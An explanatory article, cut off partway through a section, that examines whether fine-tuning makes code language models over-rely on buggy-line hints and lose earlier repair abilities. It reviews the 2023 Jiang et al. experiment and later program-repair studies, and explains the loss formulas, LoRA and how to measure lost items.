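# Whether fine-tuning makes language models over-rely on hints and lose earlier abilities

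## What fine-tuning, hints and lost abilities mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train the model in stages, starting with pre-training, which uses by far the most data. Pre-training runs the model on a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific collection. It can turn a general model into one that follows instructions, or into a specialist for a single job such as program repair, the automatic correction of faults in code.

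Fine-tuning examples often include hints, such as a marker on the faulty line of a program or a document that contains the answer to a question. These hints usually make the task easier, but the model may come to rely on them and then fail on cases it could handle before fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues raised this concern in a 2023 program-repair experiment. Testing for it takes care because several different faults can produce the same drop in a test score.

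### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

A model with pre-training alone continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, since a list of questions is a plausible thing for the text to be. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this with pairs: an input x and a desired output y. For one pair, the loss, the number that training tries to make small, has the form that Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, give for SFT in general:

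L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the parameters and yₜ for the t-th token of the desired output. The formula adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token, given the input and the correct tokens before it. Suppose the correct output has three tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22, or about 1.02. Most of the loss comes from the second token, which has the lowest probability, so training adjusts the model most strongly to make that token more likely.

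Lambert notes that pre-training uses the same loss as SFT. In SFT, however, developers normally mask the prompt x, so only the tokens of the response y count. When x contains a hint, the loss measures only how well the model predicts y with the hint in view. A high probability for y produces the same loss whether the model worked through the problem or copied what the hint gave away. To avoid this problem, Phan and colleagues show the model part of a reference solution while it generates attempts, then remove that part from the prompt before the supervised update, because leaving it in "would teach the model to rely on rationales at inference time". They give this as the reason for a design choice, and whether it holds in general is the question here.

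Fine-tuning can update all of a model's weights or train only a small addition to them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as a move from the original weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself, about 175 billion for GPT-3. The paper's alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, it trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the tuned model uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. The rank r can be tiny. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a size that occurs in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 4 trains 98,304. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, says that an update the size of the whole model seems wasteful because fine-tuning datasets are so much smaller than pre-training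 datasets.

B starts at zero, so the LoRA model behaves exactly like the original at the first step of training. Subtracting BA later restores the original model. This guarantees only that the original weights are preserved, and LoRA can still make a model lose abilities. While BA is in place, W₀ + BA can fail on a problem that W₀ alone solves.

Here, "base model" means the model as it was before the fine-tuning under study, even if earlier training had already taught it to follow instructions, because the comparison that matters is between the model before and after that fine-tuning. Many writers use the term only for a model that has been pre-trained and not trained further.

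### Hints, shortcuts and over-reliance

A *hint* is any part of the input that points to the answer without being the problem itself. For example, a comment beside line 12 of a program might read "this line is faulty".

A *shortcut* is a rule that scores well on the training data but fails where the cue it uses is missing or wrong. One example is "rewrite the marked line in the most common way and leave the rest alone". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard account of the idea, which identifies a shortcut by its success on ordinary benchmarks and its failure under harder conditions.

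*Over-reliance* means following a hint when ignoring it, or using the rest of the input, would give the right answer. For example, suppose a comment marks line 12 as faulty, but the fault is in line 15. An over-reliant model rewrites line 12, even though it repairs the same program correctly without the comment.

The term "over-reliance" comes from research on people who take advice from machines. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as something a person does, as distinct from a feeling of trust. This definition suits language models well because it can be applied without settling whether a model trusts anything. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) use a scheme in which a person makes a decision, receives advice and may then decide again. Over-reliance means switching from a correct first decision to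 follow wrong advice, while under-reliance means turning down correct advice. For a language model, a run without the hint can serve as the first decision.

In the same scheme, when a person's first decision agrees with the advice, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the advice or reached the same view independently. Similarly, when a model repairs a correctly marked line, it may have relied on the hint or found the error itself. A test set in which every hint is correct therefore gives only limited evidence of how much the model relies on hints.

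Even a correct hint can do harm if a model relies on it too much. Suppose a hint correctly marks the faulty line in a program, which compares a counter with a limit but uses the wrong variable. Only the code further up shows which variable belongs there. A model that uses only the marked line makes a very common repair for such comparisons, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and fails to fix the bug.

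Over-reliance, as used here, is judged case by case, so following hints can still be a sensible policy. If the marks are right 99 times in 100, a model that always follows them will over-rely on them for a few programs, but it may do better overall than one that second-guesses every mark.

### How a higher average can hide losses

Suppose a test has 100 faulty programs, each with the faulty line correctly marked. The base model repairs 60 of them and the fine-tuned model repairs 70, but only 50 programs are repaired by both. The fine-tuned model then repairs more programs overall but fails on 10 that the base model repaired.

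| | Tuned model repairs it | Tuned model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model repairs it | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Base model fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The fine-tuned model solved 20 programs that the base model did not, but it also had 10 *lost items*, which are test examples that the base model solves and the fine-tuned model does not. We can't work out the number of lost items from the total scores alone, because the score would also rise from 60 to 70 if the model lost nothing and gained 10, or lost 30 and gained 40.

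Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that lost knowledge matters even when the total score rises, since recalling one president does not make up for forgetting another. They sort test items into the same four cells as the table above. Other researchers call a lost item a "negative flip", a term that *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) applied to classifier upgrades. Published rates of negative flips need careful reading because the denominator varies. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all the test items, which in the example gives 10 in 100, or 10%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old model got right, which gives 10 in 60, or about 17%.

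Some apparent losses are luck, because a model may guess right on a multiple-choice question before fine-tuning and wrong after it, with no change in what it knows. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many losses guessing alone would produce. If a is the accuracy before fine-tuning, b the accuracy after it and k the number of options, the expected share of questions lost this way is (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b). The first factor estimates the share of lucky guesses before fine-tuning, and the second is the error rate after it. With accuracies of 60% and 70% on four-option questions, the result is 4%. If a model lost 10 of 100 questions, guessing would therefore account for about 4 of them, and only about 6 would need another explanation. The estimate assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any option, and that its guesses before and after fine-tuning are independent.

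Random guessing will seldom repair a program, but chance also matters because models usually pick each token by a weighted draw, so the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If a model repairs a program half the time, comparing two of its runs will show the program as "lost" a quarter of the time. To account for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, runs every item ten times on each model and counts a change only when it is larger than measurement error would explain. For simplicity, the example of 100 programs here leaves out this variation between runs.

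### Two models, three kinds of input

To find out whether the hint caused the tuned model to lose 10 programs, an experimenter has to run both the base and tuned models on the same programs with a correct hint, no hint and a misleading hint, for a total of six runs. The number of lost programs alone does not show the cause.

*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025), which tests mathematical and logical reasoning, provides a model for the three inputs. Its prompt without a hint leaves out one line of the prompt with a hint and is otherwise identical. For the mathematical problems, misleading hints are made by multiplying the right answer by a random factor between 0.1 and 10, then shifting the result by up to 100 in either direction to get a wrong but plausible number. In program repair, an equivalent misleading hint would mark a line that has nothing wrong with it.

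Continue the example with invented results for all six runs, in programs repaired out of 100:

| | Correct hint | No hint | Misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 52 | 44 |
| Tuned model | 70 | 58 | 23 |

With a misleading mark, the base model repairs 8 fewer programs than with no mark, and the tuned model repairs 35 fewer. Almost any model will do somewhat worse when its input contains a falsehood, so only the extra drop can come from the fine-tuning. Without marks (the middle column), the tuned model still beats the base model, so these results show no sign of a general decline in repair skill. If it had repaired only 25 programs without marks and 23 with false ones, the false marks would be doing little harm, and the fall from the base model's 52 would need a different explanation.

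The totals can again hide what happened to particular programs, so the experimenter reruns the tuned model on the 10 lost ones without the mark. Suppose it now repairs 7. It can clearly still repair those 7, and the mark was getting in the way, which points to the hint as the cause. The other 3 fail with or without the mark, which points to another cause.

With real models, the 7 recoveries would need a control, because some failures will succeed by chance when rerun, whatever changed in between. An experimenter could rerun the same 10 programs with the mark left in and count how many succeed. If 2 do, removing the mark accounts for about 5 of the 7 recoveries.

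Three different things can lie behind a lost item:

- **The model follows the hint too readily.** It can solve the problem but lets the hint decide. Removing the hint brings the right answer back, and a misleading hint does much more damage than it does to the base model.
- **The ability has weakened.** Training changed the parameters in a way that spoiled something they used to do. The model fails with or without the hint, and rewording the prompt does not help.
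- **The ability remains, but the new prompt format does not bring it out.** The model fails under the prompt that the test uses and succeeds under another one.

The last possibility is easy to overlook because the test itself can create it. If every fine-tuning example had a marked line, a program without a mark is unfamiliar input, and a poor result on it may reflect the strange format more than any lack of skill. The choice of template alone can change scores, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) advises evaluators to use the prompt format a model was trained to handle. Harmon and colleagues similarly caution that their measure of forgetting may count knowledge as lost when the model still has it but the test fails to draw it out.

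The next step for the 3 programs that stayed broken is to try other prompts, such as the format that worked for the base model or one that starts with a few solved examples. One success would show that the ability survived, but repeated failures would only make real loss more likely, since an untried prompt might still work.

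## The 2023 program-repair experiment

In *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models pre-trained on code could compete with the specialised repair tools of the time, and how much fine-tuning would help. They had not set out to study hints, but they also varied whether a model could see the buggy line, meaning the line or lines that a repair has to change. They found bugs that several models had fixed before fine-tuning but failed to fix afterwards, and concluded that the tuned models depended too much on the buggy line. In the abstract, they wrote more cautiously that tuned models "could potentially over-rely on buggy lines".

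The paper's examples make that explanation plausible, but the totals are harder to interpret because Jiang and colleagues did not run the tuned models with the buggy line hidden.

### Ten models and 442 bugs

The ten models came from four families (PLBART, CodeT5, CodeGen and InCoder) and had between 60 million and 6 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them on large collections of public code, mostly to predict the next token or fill in missing pieces. None had specific training in program repair.

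All 442 test bugs were *single-hunk* Java bugs, meaning the lines to change form one unbroken block. More than half (238) came from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. Jiang and colleagues took 130 from version 1.2 and 108 from the bugs added in version 2.0. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) released the first version, with 357 bugs from five projects, because researchers testing software tools had often relied on artificial faults. Version 3.0.1 has 854 active bugs.

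Another 40 bugs came from QuixBugs, a set of short programs for well-known algorithms. The programs come from the Quixey Challenge, which gave programmers one minute to fix a one-line bug, according to *How Small is Enough?* (2025). One program sorts a list by splitting it into values below and above a chosen value. It loses any duplicates of that value because the code tests for "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to".

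Jiang and colleagues made the last 164 bugs themselves. They translated the solutions and tests from HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, into Java and planted bugs by hand. Some of these bugs are a single wrong operator, while others need changes to several lines. They called the result HumanEval-Java.

Jiang and colleagues built HumanEval-Java because the models might have seen the other bugs in pre-training. CodeSearchNet, a common source of training data, includes four of the code repositories behind Defects4J, and BigQuery, another source, contains all of Defects4J. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) also found 80% of Defects4J in The Stack, a widely used pre-training dataset. Jiang and colleagues thought the danger was limited, since a model would usually have seen either the faulty code or the repaired code, but not the two as a pair. However,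 seeing the repaired code alone may be enough to distort a test of hints. A model that has memorised the repaired function can fill a gap in it from memory, and a comment containing the wrong code might disrupt its recall. The HumanEval-Java results are therefore the most useful here.

Each model produced ten candidate patches for each bug. Jiang and colleagues ran the tests on the patched programs and took the first patch that passed all of them. They counted it as correct only if a manual check showed that it did the same thing as the developer's repair.

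QuixBugs has since become too easy to distinguish between good repair tools. *DebugRepair* (2026) describes a system that adds print statements to a faulty program and gives the printed values to a language model. Using GPT-3.5, the system repairs all 40 QuixBugs programs in both Java and Python. With the same model, it correctly repairs 224 bugs from the two Defects4J versions, which contain 483 bugs that can be fixed within a single function. Like many recent repair studies, *DebugRepair* gives the model the exact location of every bug, so models in this field are routinely tested with a hint that is always correct.

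### The buggy line as a hint

Jiang and colleagues illustrate their prompts with Chart-20, a Defects4J bug from a library for drawing charts. A constructor receives one paint and stroke for a marker and another pair for the marker's outline, but it passes the first pair on twice. With the buggy line shown, the prompt looks roughly like this:

```
public ValueMarker(...) {
    // buggy line: super(paint, stroke, paint, stroke, alpha);
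    [placeholder for the missing code]
    this.value = value;
}
```

The correct replacement is `super(paint, stroke, outlinePaint, outlineStroke, alpha);`. The prompt without the buggy line leaves out the comment and is otherwise the same.

Both versions of the prompt show where the bug is, and the comment adds only the faulty code. This code is an unusual hint because copying it unchanged always restores the bug, yet it often contains most of the correct answer. In Chart-20, for example, three of the five arguments are already correct.

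The details of the prompt depended on how each family had learned to read and write code:

| Family | Sizes | Prompt without the buggy line | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLBART | 140M, 400M | The function, with a placeholder for the buggy line | The whole repaired function |
| CodeT5 | 60M, 220M, 770M | The function, with a placeholder for the buggy line | The replacement lines only |
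| CodeGen | 350M, 2B, 6B | The function up to the buggy line | The replacement and the rest of the function |
| InCoder | 1B, 6B | The function, with a placeholder for the buggy line | The replacement and the rest of the function |

Before fine-tuning, all ten models fixed fewer bugs when the buggy line was included as a comment. The loss ranged from 6% for the largest InCoder model to 78% for the 220M CodeT5 model. In FLIP_CASE, a HumanEval-Java program that should swap upper-case and lower-case letters, the buggy line converts a lower-case letter to lower case. The models correctly wrote a conversion to upper case when that line was left out, but when it was included, InCoder repeated it word for word and CodeGen deleted it. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to the models never having learned to use such comments during pre-training.

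Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, similarly found that language models solved more competitive-programming problems when they wrote a solution from scratch than when they had to patch a faulty one, even if the faulty one needed only a small change.

Seeing the buggy line did help the models fix some bugs. In Chart-8, a constructor receives a time zone but uses a default instead. Models given the buggy line kept its structure and put in the right time zone, while those without it produced wrong fixes because the surrounding code contained too little information.

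### Results after fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues used 143,666 pairs of faulty and repaired code for fine-tuning. According to *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (Macháček, Grishina and colleagues, 2025), the pairs come from changes that Java developers made on GitHub between 2011 and 2018, excluding any from the projects in Defects4J. Jiang and colleagues trained each model on 129,300 pairs in a single pass and used the other 14,366 to choose settings.

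All ten models now had the same prompt, which always gave the buggy line as a comment, and they learned to write only the replacement lines. Jiang and colleagues tested the tuned models with this prompt too. The numbers of correct repairs, out of 442, were:

| Model | Before tuning, line hidden | Before tuning, line shown | After tuning, line shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLBART 140M | 72 | 36 | 94 |
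| PLBART 400M | 85 | 62 | 111 |
| CodeT5 60M | 9 | 5 | 89 |
| CodeT5 220M | 9 | 2 | 116 |
| CodeT5 770M | 11 | 4 | 125 |
| CodeGen 350M | 44 | 28 | 113 |
| CodeGen 2B | 79 | 58 | 126 |
| CodeGen 6B | 81 | 73 | 131 |
| InCoder 1B | 74 | 61 | 133 |
| InCoder 6B | 105 | 99 | 161 |

(For the tuned CodeGen 350M, the paper prints a total of 96, but its results on the four sets of bugs add up to 113.)

Every model fixed more bugs after fine-tuning. KNOD, the best of the specialised tools, fixed 61 of the same bugs. The largest InCoder model fixed more than that even before fine-tuning, and afterwards it fixed 100 more than KNOD. The CodeT5 models improved most, having fixed almost no bugs before fine-tuning.

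The experiment tested ten models on four sets of bugs (counting the two Defects4J versions separately), giving 40 scores to compare before and after fine-tuning. The only score that fell was that of PLBART-large, the 400M-parameter PLBART model, on HumanEval-Java, which dropped from 52 correct repairs to 48.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using the largest model of each family and testing on HumanEval-Java. Three of the four models scored as follows:

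| Training pairs | PLBART-large | CodeT5 770M | InCoder 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, line hidden | 52 | 6 | 59 |
| 100 | 27 | 22 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 51 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 42 | 59 | 73 |
| 50,000 | 49 | 52 | 76 |
| 129,300 | 48 | 54 | 70 |

The fourth, CodeGen 6B, reached its best score of 64 with 10,000 pairs and dropped to 52 with the full set. So CodeT5, CodeGen and InCoder did worse with the full set than with a smaller one. PLBART-large improved over almost the whole range of training-set sizes, but never got back to the 52 it had scored without tuning.

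The late declines could come from a growing dependence on the buggy line, or from a mismatch between the training data and the test. The training data consists of changes to real software projects, while HumanEval-Java consists of small exercises. A model that adapts closely to project changes may get worse at small exercises whether or not it sees a hint. Since the tuned models always saw the buggy line, the scores can't show which explanation is right. PLBART-large doesn't fit the first explanation well, because it mostly improved as training went on.

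### SORT_NUMBERS and NEXT_PALINDROME

The best evidence for over-reliance in the paper is a single HumanEval-Java program called SORT_NUMBERS. It takes a string of number words, such as "three one five", and should put them in order of value. Near the top, a table named `value_map` links each word to its number: "zero" to 0, "one" to 1 and so on. The program splits the string into a list, and then comes the buggy line:

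`Collections.sort(number_array);`

This sorts the words alphabetically, giving "five one three" instead of the correct "one three five". To repair it, a programmer has to notice the table further up and make the sort use it.

Before fine-tuning and with the line hidden, the PLBART, CodeGen and InCoder models did so. They wrote a sort that looks up each word in `value_map` and compares the numbers:

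`Collections.sort(number_array, (a, b) -> value_map.get(a).compareTo(value_map.get(b)));`

After fine-tuning, with the line shown, all three families failed. The paper gives one patch for each:

- PLBART wrote `Arrays.sort(number_array);`
- CodeGen wrote `Collections.sort(number_array, new String[0]);`
- InCoder wrote `number_array.sort();`

All three are small variations on the buggy line, and none uses `value_map`. They also would not compile. The first passes a list to a method that accepts only arrays, the second supplies an empty array where Java requires a rule for comparing items, and the third leaves that rule out.

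The specialised tools failed in much the same way. CURE and Recoder returned the buggy line unchanged, and KNOD replaced the sort with a call to something named `odd_count`. Jiang and colleagues had already seen these tools make shallow edits when repairing other bugs. In a QuixBugs program for the greatest common divisor, the tools swapped or deleted pieces of the buggy line without producing a working algorithm. PLBART, CodeGen and InCoder could complete the same function correctly before tuning, without seeing the buggy line, and Jiang and colleagues think this is because the models knew what "gcd" stands for. The specialised tools had learned repair from pairs of faulty and fixed code, always with the faulty line in view, and fine-tuning gave the language models the same kind of training. Jiang and colleagues speak of over-reliance mainly because of this resemblance, and they suggest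 that the many small fixes in the training data may have caused the over-reliance.

The result was the opposite for NEXT_PALINDROME, a QuixBugs program that takes the digits of a number and finds the next larger number that reads the same in both directions. When every digit is 9, the answer is a 1, some zeros and another 1, so 999 leads to 1001. The buggy line adds as many zeros as the original number has digits, which is one too many, so the program returns 10001.

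No model could fix this bug before tuning, with or without the buggy line. PLBART and CodeGen added the original digits in place of the zeros, CodeT5 wrote unrelated code, and InCoder deleted the line. After tuning, the models kept the line and correctly changed `digit_list.length` to `digit_list.length-1`.

The buggy line in NEXT_PALINDROME needs only a small edit. The buggy line in SORT_NUMBERS is also part of the right answer, but the rest has to come from elsewhere in the program. Fine-tuning would produce both results if it taught the models to make small edits to whatever line they were shown. But two hand-picked programs can't establish that it did, and the comparison for SORT_NUMBERS is incomplete.

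### The run that is missing

Jiang and colleagues compare the base model without a hint to the fine-tuned model given the buggy line as a hint, so the difference mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the hint. This applies both to SORT_NUMBERS, which the base model fixed and the fine-tuned model did not, and to PLBART-large's fall from 52 to 48.

The base models did better without the buggy line, so these two conditions compare each model's best performance before tuning with its performance afterwards. This is a sensible way to find out whether tuning is worth the trouble, but it can't show how tuning affected the model's use of the hint.

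Comparing like with like changes the picture. With the line shown both times, all ten models improved, by between 49 and 121 repairs. PLBART-large went from 62 to 111. Its one decline seems to disappear as well, because a figure in the paper includes scores on HumanEval-Java for base models that could see the buggy line, and PLBART-large's appears to be 38:

| PLBART-large on HumanEval-Java | Line hidden | Line shown |
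|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 52 | 38 |
| After tuning | not run | 48 |

On the same kind of input, fine-tuning would then have gained 10 repairs.

The figure plots four such scores (38, 1, 47 and 54), and PLBART-large's is most likely 38. If it were 47, tuning would still have produced a gain, though of only one repair. A score of 54 would mean a loss, but it hardly fits the other results. PLBART-large fixed 62 bugs in total with the line shown, so a score of 54 would imply that it fixed only 8 of the 278 bugs outside HumanEval-Java, compared with 33 when the line was hidden.

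None of this rules out over-reliance. A model that gains from a hint overall can still follow it too closely in some cases, and SORT_NUMBERS may be one of them. One test would be to give the tuned models that program with the buggy line hidden. A correct repair would suggest that the hint caused the earlier failure, while another failure would suggest a weakened ability or trouble with the unfamiliar prompt, since every training example had shown the buggy line.

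In their earlier comparison, Jiang and colleagues tested the base models on SORT_NUMBERS with the buggy line shown, but the paper doesn't give the result for this program. FLIP_CASE shows that a buggy line could mislead a model before any fine-tuning. If the base models also failed on SORT_NUMBERS when shown the line, then the problem existed before fine-tuning and fine-tuning didn't fix it.

The prompts also changed in ways unrelated to the hint. The fine-tuning prompt dropped the placeholder that PLBART, CodeT5 and InCoder had learned to fill during pre-training. PLBART, which used to write out the whole function, now had to produce only the replacement lines, and CodeGen could see the code after the bug for the first time. The new format may well have hurt PLBART-large. After 100 training pairs it fixed only 27 HumanEval-Java bugs, compared with apparently 38 before any tuning when it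 was shown the buggy line. A hundred examples seem too few to destroy a skill or build a strong habit. A half-learned output format would explain the drop more easily, and it would also fit the later recovery to 49.

Even taken at face value, the fall from 52 to 48 is small and could be due to chance. The evidence for a real decline would be strongest if the tuned model lost four programs and gained none. But if tuning were as likely to gain a program as to lose one, all four changes would still go in the same direction one time in eight. If the model also gained some programs, chance would explain the fall even more easily.

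Testing errors could also produce a gap of this size. *Decided or Open?* (2026) examined the stored test results of *RepairLLaMA* (Silva, Fang and Monperrus, 2023), a later fine-tuning study that used the same benchmark. On HumanEval-Java, 440 of the 2,849 patches that copied the developer's fix (15.4%) were recorded as failures. Jiang and colleagues ran their own tests, which may have been more reliable, but errors at half that rate could move a score of about 50 by 4.

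Jiang and colleagues do not report how many bugs the models could fix before fine-tuning but not after. They write that tuned models "sometimes" over-rely on buggy lines and illustrate this with SORT_NUMBERS. PLBART-large's total on HumanEval-Java fell by 4 programs, so it lost at least 4. InCoder 6B's total rose from 59 to 70, so the SORT_NUMBERS example is the only evidence that it lost any.

Much of this could still be settled using the paper's public archive. It contains the main result files, according to the description hosted by ICSE (2023), the software-engineering conference that accepted the paper. Jiang and colleagues say it also includes the generated patches and the tuned models. Anyone could use the patches to count the lost bugs, and could run the tuned models on the same 442 programs with the buggy line removed.

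## Later program-repair studies with and without the buggy line

Fine-tuning can make a model much worse at program repair even when the model never sees the buggy line. Macháček and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on the data that Jiang and colleagues had used, but left the buggy line out of the input. Several models got much worse at repairing small programs, and the worst affected, StarCoder-3b, went from 94 repairs to 37. Because these models were not given the buggy line, dependence on it cannot explain their losses.

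### Fine-tuning with the buggy line left out

Macháček and colleagues left out the buggy line because including it had given mixed results with untuned models. The input for StarCoder and DeepSeekCoder, two model families trained to fill gaps in code, still had a gap where the line had been. This gap marked the bug's location both before and after tuning, but the models had no faulty code to copy or lightly edit.

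A program counted as repaired if at least one of ten patches passed all its tests. Researchers call such a patch *plausible* because it may still be wrong in ways the tests miss. Jiang and colleagues also checked patches by hand, so their counts are stricter.

The table gives results for seven of the ten models under full fine-tuning. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model | HumanEval-Java, untuned | After 1 epoch | After 3 epochs | Defects4J, untuned | After 3 epochs |
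|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-large | 2 | 36 | 47 | 4 | 72 |
| Bloom-1b7 | 15 | 10 | 23 | 10 | 53 |
| CodeGen-350M | 25 | 43 | 42 | 12 | 61 |
| CodeGen-2B | 44 | 25 | 36 | 20 | 64 |
| StarCoder-1b | 69 | 41 | 49 | 62 | 71 |
| StarCoder-3b | 94 | 26 | 37 | 63 | 63 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3b | 94 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 80 |

On the small programs in QuixBugs, fine-tuning improved the weak models but made the strong ones worse. DeepSeekCoder-1.3b dropped from 33 repairs to 15. On Defects4J, every model held steady or improved. Macháček and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between training on project changes and testing on short exercises, and to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

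DeepSeekCoder-1.3b certainly overfit to some extent, since after three epochs it reproduced the developer's exact fix for 82% of the training pairs but only 26% of the pairs held back for checking. However, the timing suggests that overfitting was not the main cause of the lost repairs. All four models that lost repairs on HumanEval-Java did worst after the first epoch and then partly recovered, while DeepSeekCoder's loss on the held-back pairs stayed at 0.44 for two epochs and rose to 0.56 in the third. Most of the damage therefore came before this sign of overfitting, which fits a data mismatch better.

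The mismatch can't fully explain the damage either, because LoRA fine-tuning on the same data didn't cause it. With LoRA, DeepSeekCoder-1.3b made 106 repairs on HumanEval-Java and 100 on Defects4J, beating the untuned model on both. The number of epochs doesn't explain the difference, since the LoRA results come from a single epoch and full fine-tuning had also brought the model down to 54 repairs after one epoch.

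LoRA trained only about 0.12% as many parameters as the model contains, so it could adapt the model to project changes much less freely. The fully tuned model became better at predicting those changes, matching the developer's fix on 26% of the held-back pairs after three epochs, against 12% with LoRA. It seems to have specialised in one kind of repair at the expense of another.

This weakens the case for over-reliance in the 2023 experiment, where mismatched data was already the rival explanation. Results for CodeGen-2B, which appears in both studies, suggest that the buggy line may even help prevent a drop in performance after fine-tuning. The model's HumanEval-Java score did not fall in 2023, when the tuned model saw the line, but in the later study it fell from 44 to 25 after one epoch of tuning without the line. The prompts and training settings also differed, so this comparison is only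 suggestive.

Macháček and colleagues did not test PLBART or InCoder, and they did not examine SORT_NUMBERS. Over-reliance could still explain that failure.

### Newer models gain from the buggy line before tuning

All ten untuned models in the 2023 experiment did worse when they could see the buggy line. Newer models often do better, at least on real projects. Macháček and colleagues tested six untuned models from the CodeLlama, DeepSeekCoder and StarCoder families, and all six repaired more Defects4J bugs with the line shown:

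| Untuned model | Defects4J, line hidden | Line shown | HumanEval-Java, line hidden | Line shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama2-7b | 83 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3b | 72 | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7b | 89 | 103 | 107 | 105 |
| StarCoder-1b | 62 | 74 | 69 | 70 |
| StarCoder-3b | 63 | 87 | 94 | 85 |
| StarCoder-7b | 82 | 96 | 91 | 91 |

Including the buggy line made little difference on HumanEval-Java, except that StarCoder-3b made nine fewer repairs. None of the six models improved on QuixBugs when given the line. Across all 45 comparisons, including those with the older models, the line did not help in 29.

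A likely reason for the contrast is that the purpose of a short exercise is usually clear from the function's name and the remaining code, while in a large project the faulty line may be the only place in the input where the right method or variable appears. Some models can use a buggy line well without any training in repair, so the 2023 finding doesn't hold for all untuned models.

### Hiding and showing the faulty code in RepairLLaMA

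Silva and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the hint. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B with LoRA on 30,000 to 50,000 bug fixes from Java projects on GitHub, training a separate version for each way of presenting a bug. They label the input formats IR and the output formats OR:

- **IR1:** the faulty function as written, with no sign of where the bug is.
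- **IR2:** the function with comments marking the start and end of the faulty region.
- **IR3:** the function with the faulty region replaced by a gap.
- **IR4:** the same gap, with the removed code in a comment just before it.
- **OR1:** the whole repaired function.
- **OR2:** only the code that replaces the faulty region.
- **OR3 and OR4:** a list of deleted and added lines, with three lines or one line of surrounding code.

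The faulty region runs from the first line that needs changing to the last, so it can include correct lines. This makes it a less precise hint than the exact buggy lines.

Silva and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it matched the developer's fix or if they judged it equivalent. They used Defects4J, HumanEval-Java, and GitBug-Java, a set of bugs from 2023 too recent to have been in CodeLlama's training data.

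| Format | Fine-tuned? | Defects4J (488 bugs) | HumanEval-Java (162) | GitBug-Java (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR3 × OR2, code hidden | No | 83 | 103 | 12 |
| IR3 × OR2, code hidden | Yes | 102 | 99 | 13 |
| IR4 × OR2, code shown | No | 69 | 91 | 13 |
| IR4 × OR2, code shown | Yes | 144 | 109 | 20 |
| IR2 × OR2, code shown | Yes | 139 | 108 | 19 |
| IR1 × OR1, no location | Yes | 45 | 72 | 4 |
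| IR1 × OR3, no location | Yes | 24 | 37 | 1 |
| IR1 × OR4, no location | Yes | 3 | 4 | 1 |

On HumanEval-Java, fine-tuning lowered the score from 103 to 99 when the faulty code was hidden and raised it from 91 to 109 when the code was shown. If dependence on faulty code were the main danger, fine-tuning should have had the opposite effects.

Silva and colleagues suggest *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier knowledge during further training, as one explanation, and the mismatch between project changes and small exercises as another. They think showing the model the faulty code partly made up for the forgetting.

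However, a drop of four repairs is weak evidence of forgetting, especially given the testing errors later found in this study's stored results. The number of patches with the same code structure as the developer's fix fell more, from 81 to 68. But a patch can be correct without matching the developer's, so this drop partly reflects a change in how the model writes its repairs.

The low scores for IR1 don't show that fine-tuning made the model worse, because the paper gives no untuned results for that format. IR1 is also a harder task, since the model has to find the bug as well as fix it.

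Fine-tuning taught the model to use the faulty code as a hint. On Defects4J, the untuned model made 14 fewer repairs when it was shown the code, while the tuned version that saw the code made 42 more than the tuned version that did not.

Silva and colleagues' results don't show whether the tuned model had also come to need the hint, because they tested each tuned version only with the input format it was trained on. They never hid the faulty code from a model that had been trained with it. The 2023 experiment didn't include this test either.

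### How many bugs the tuned models lost

In *An Empirical Study on Fine-tuning Large Language Models of Code*, Huang, Meng and colleagues isolated the effect of telling a model where a bug is. They fine-tuned five models of 125 to 220 million parameters. In one format, CR1, the model received an unmarked faulty function and wrote out the whole repaired function. CR2 added markers around the faulty code in the input and the repaired code in the output.

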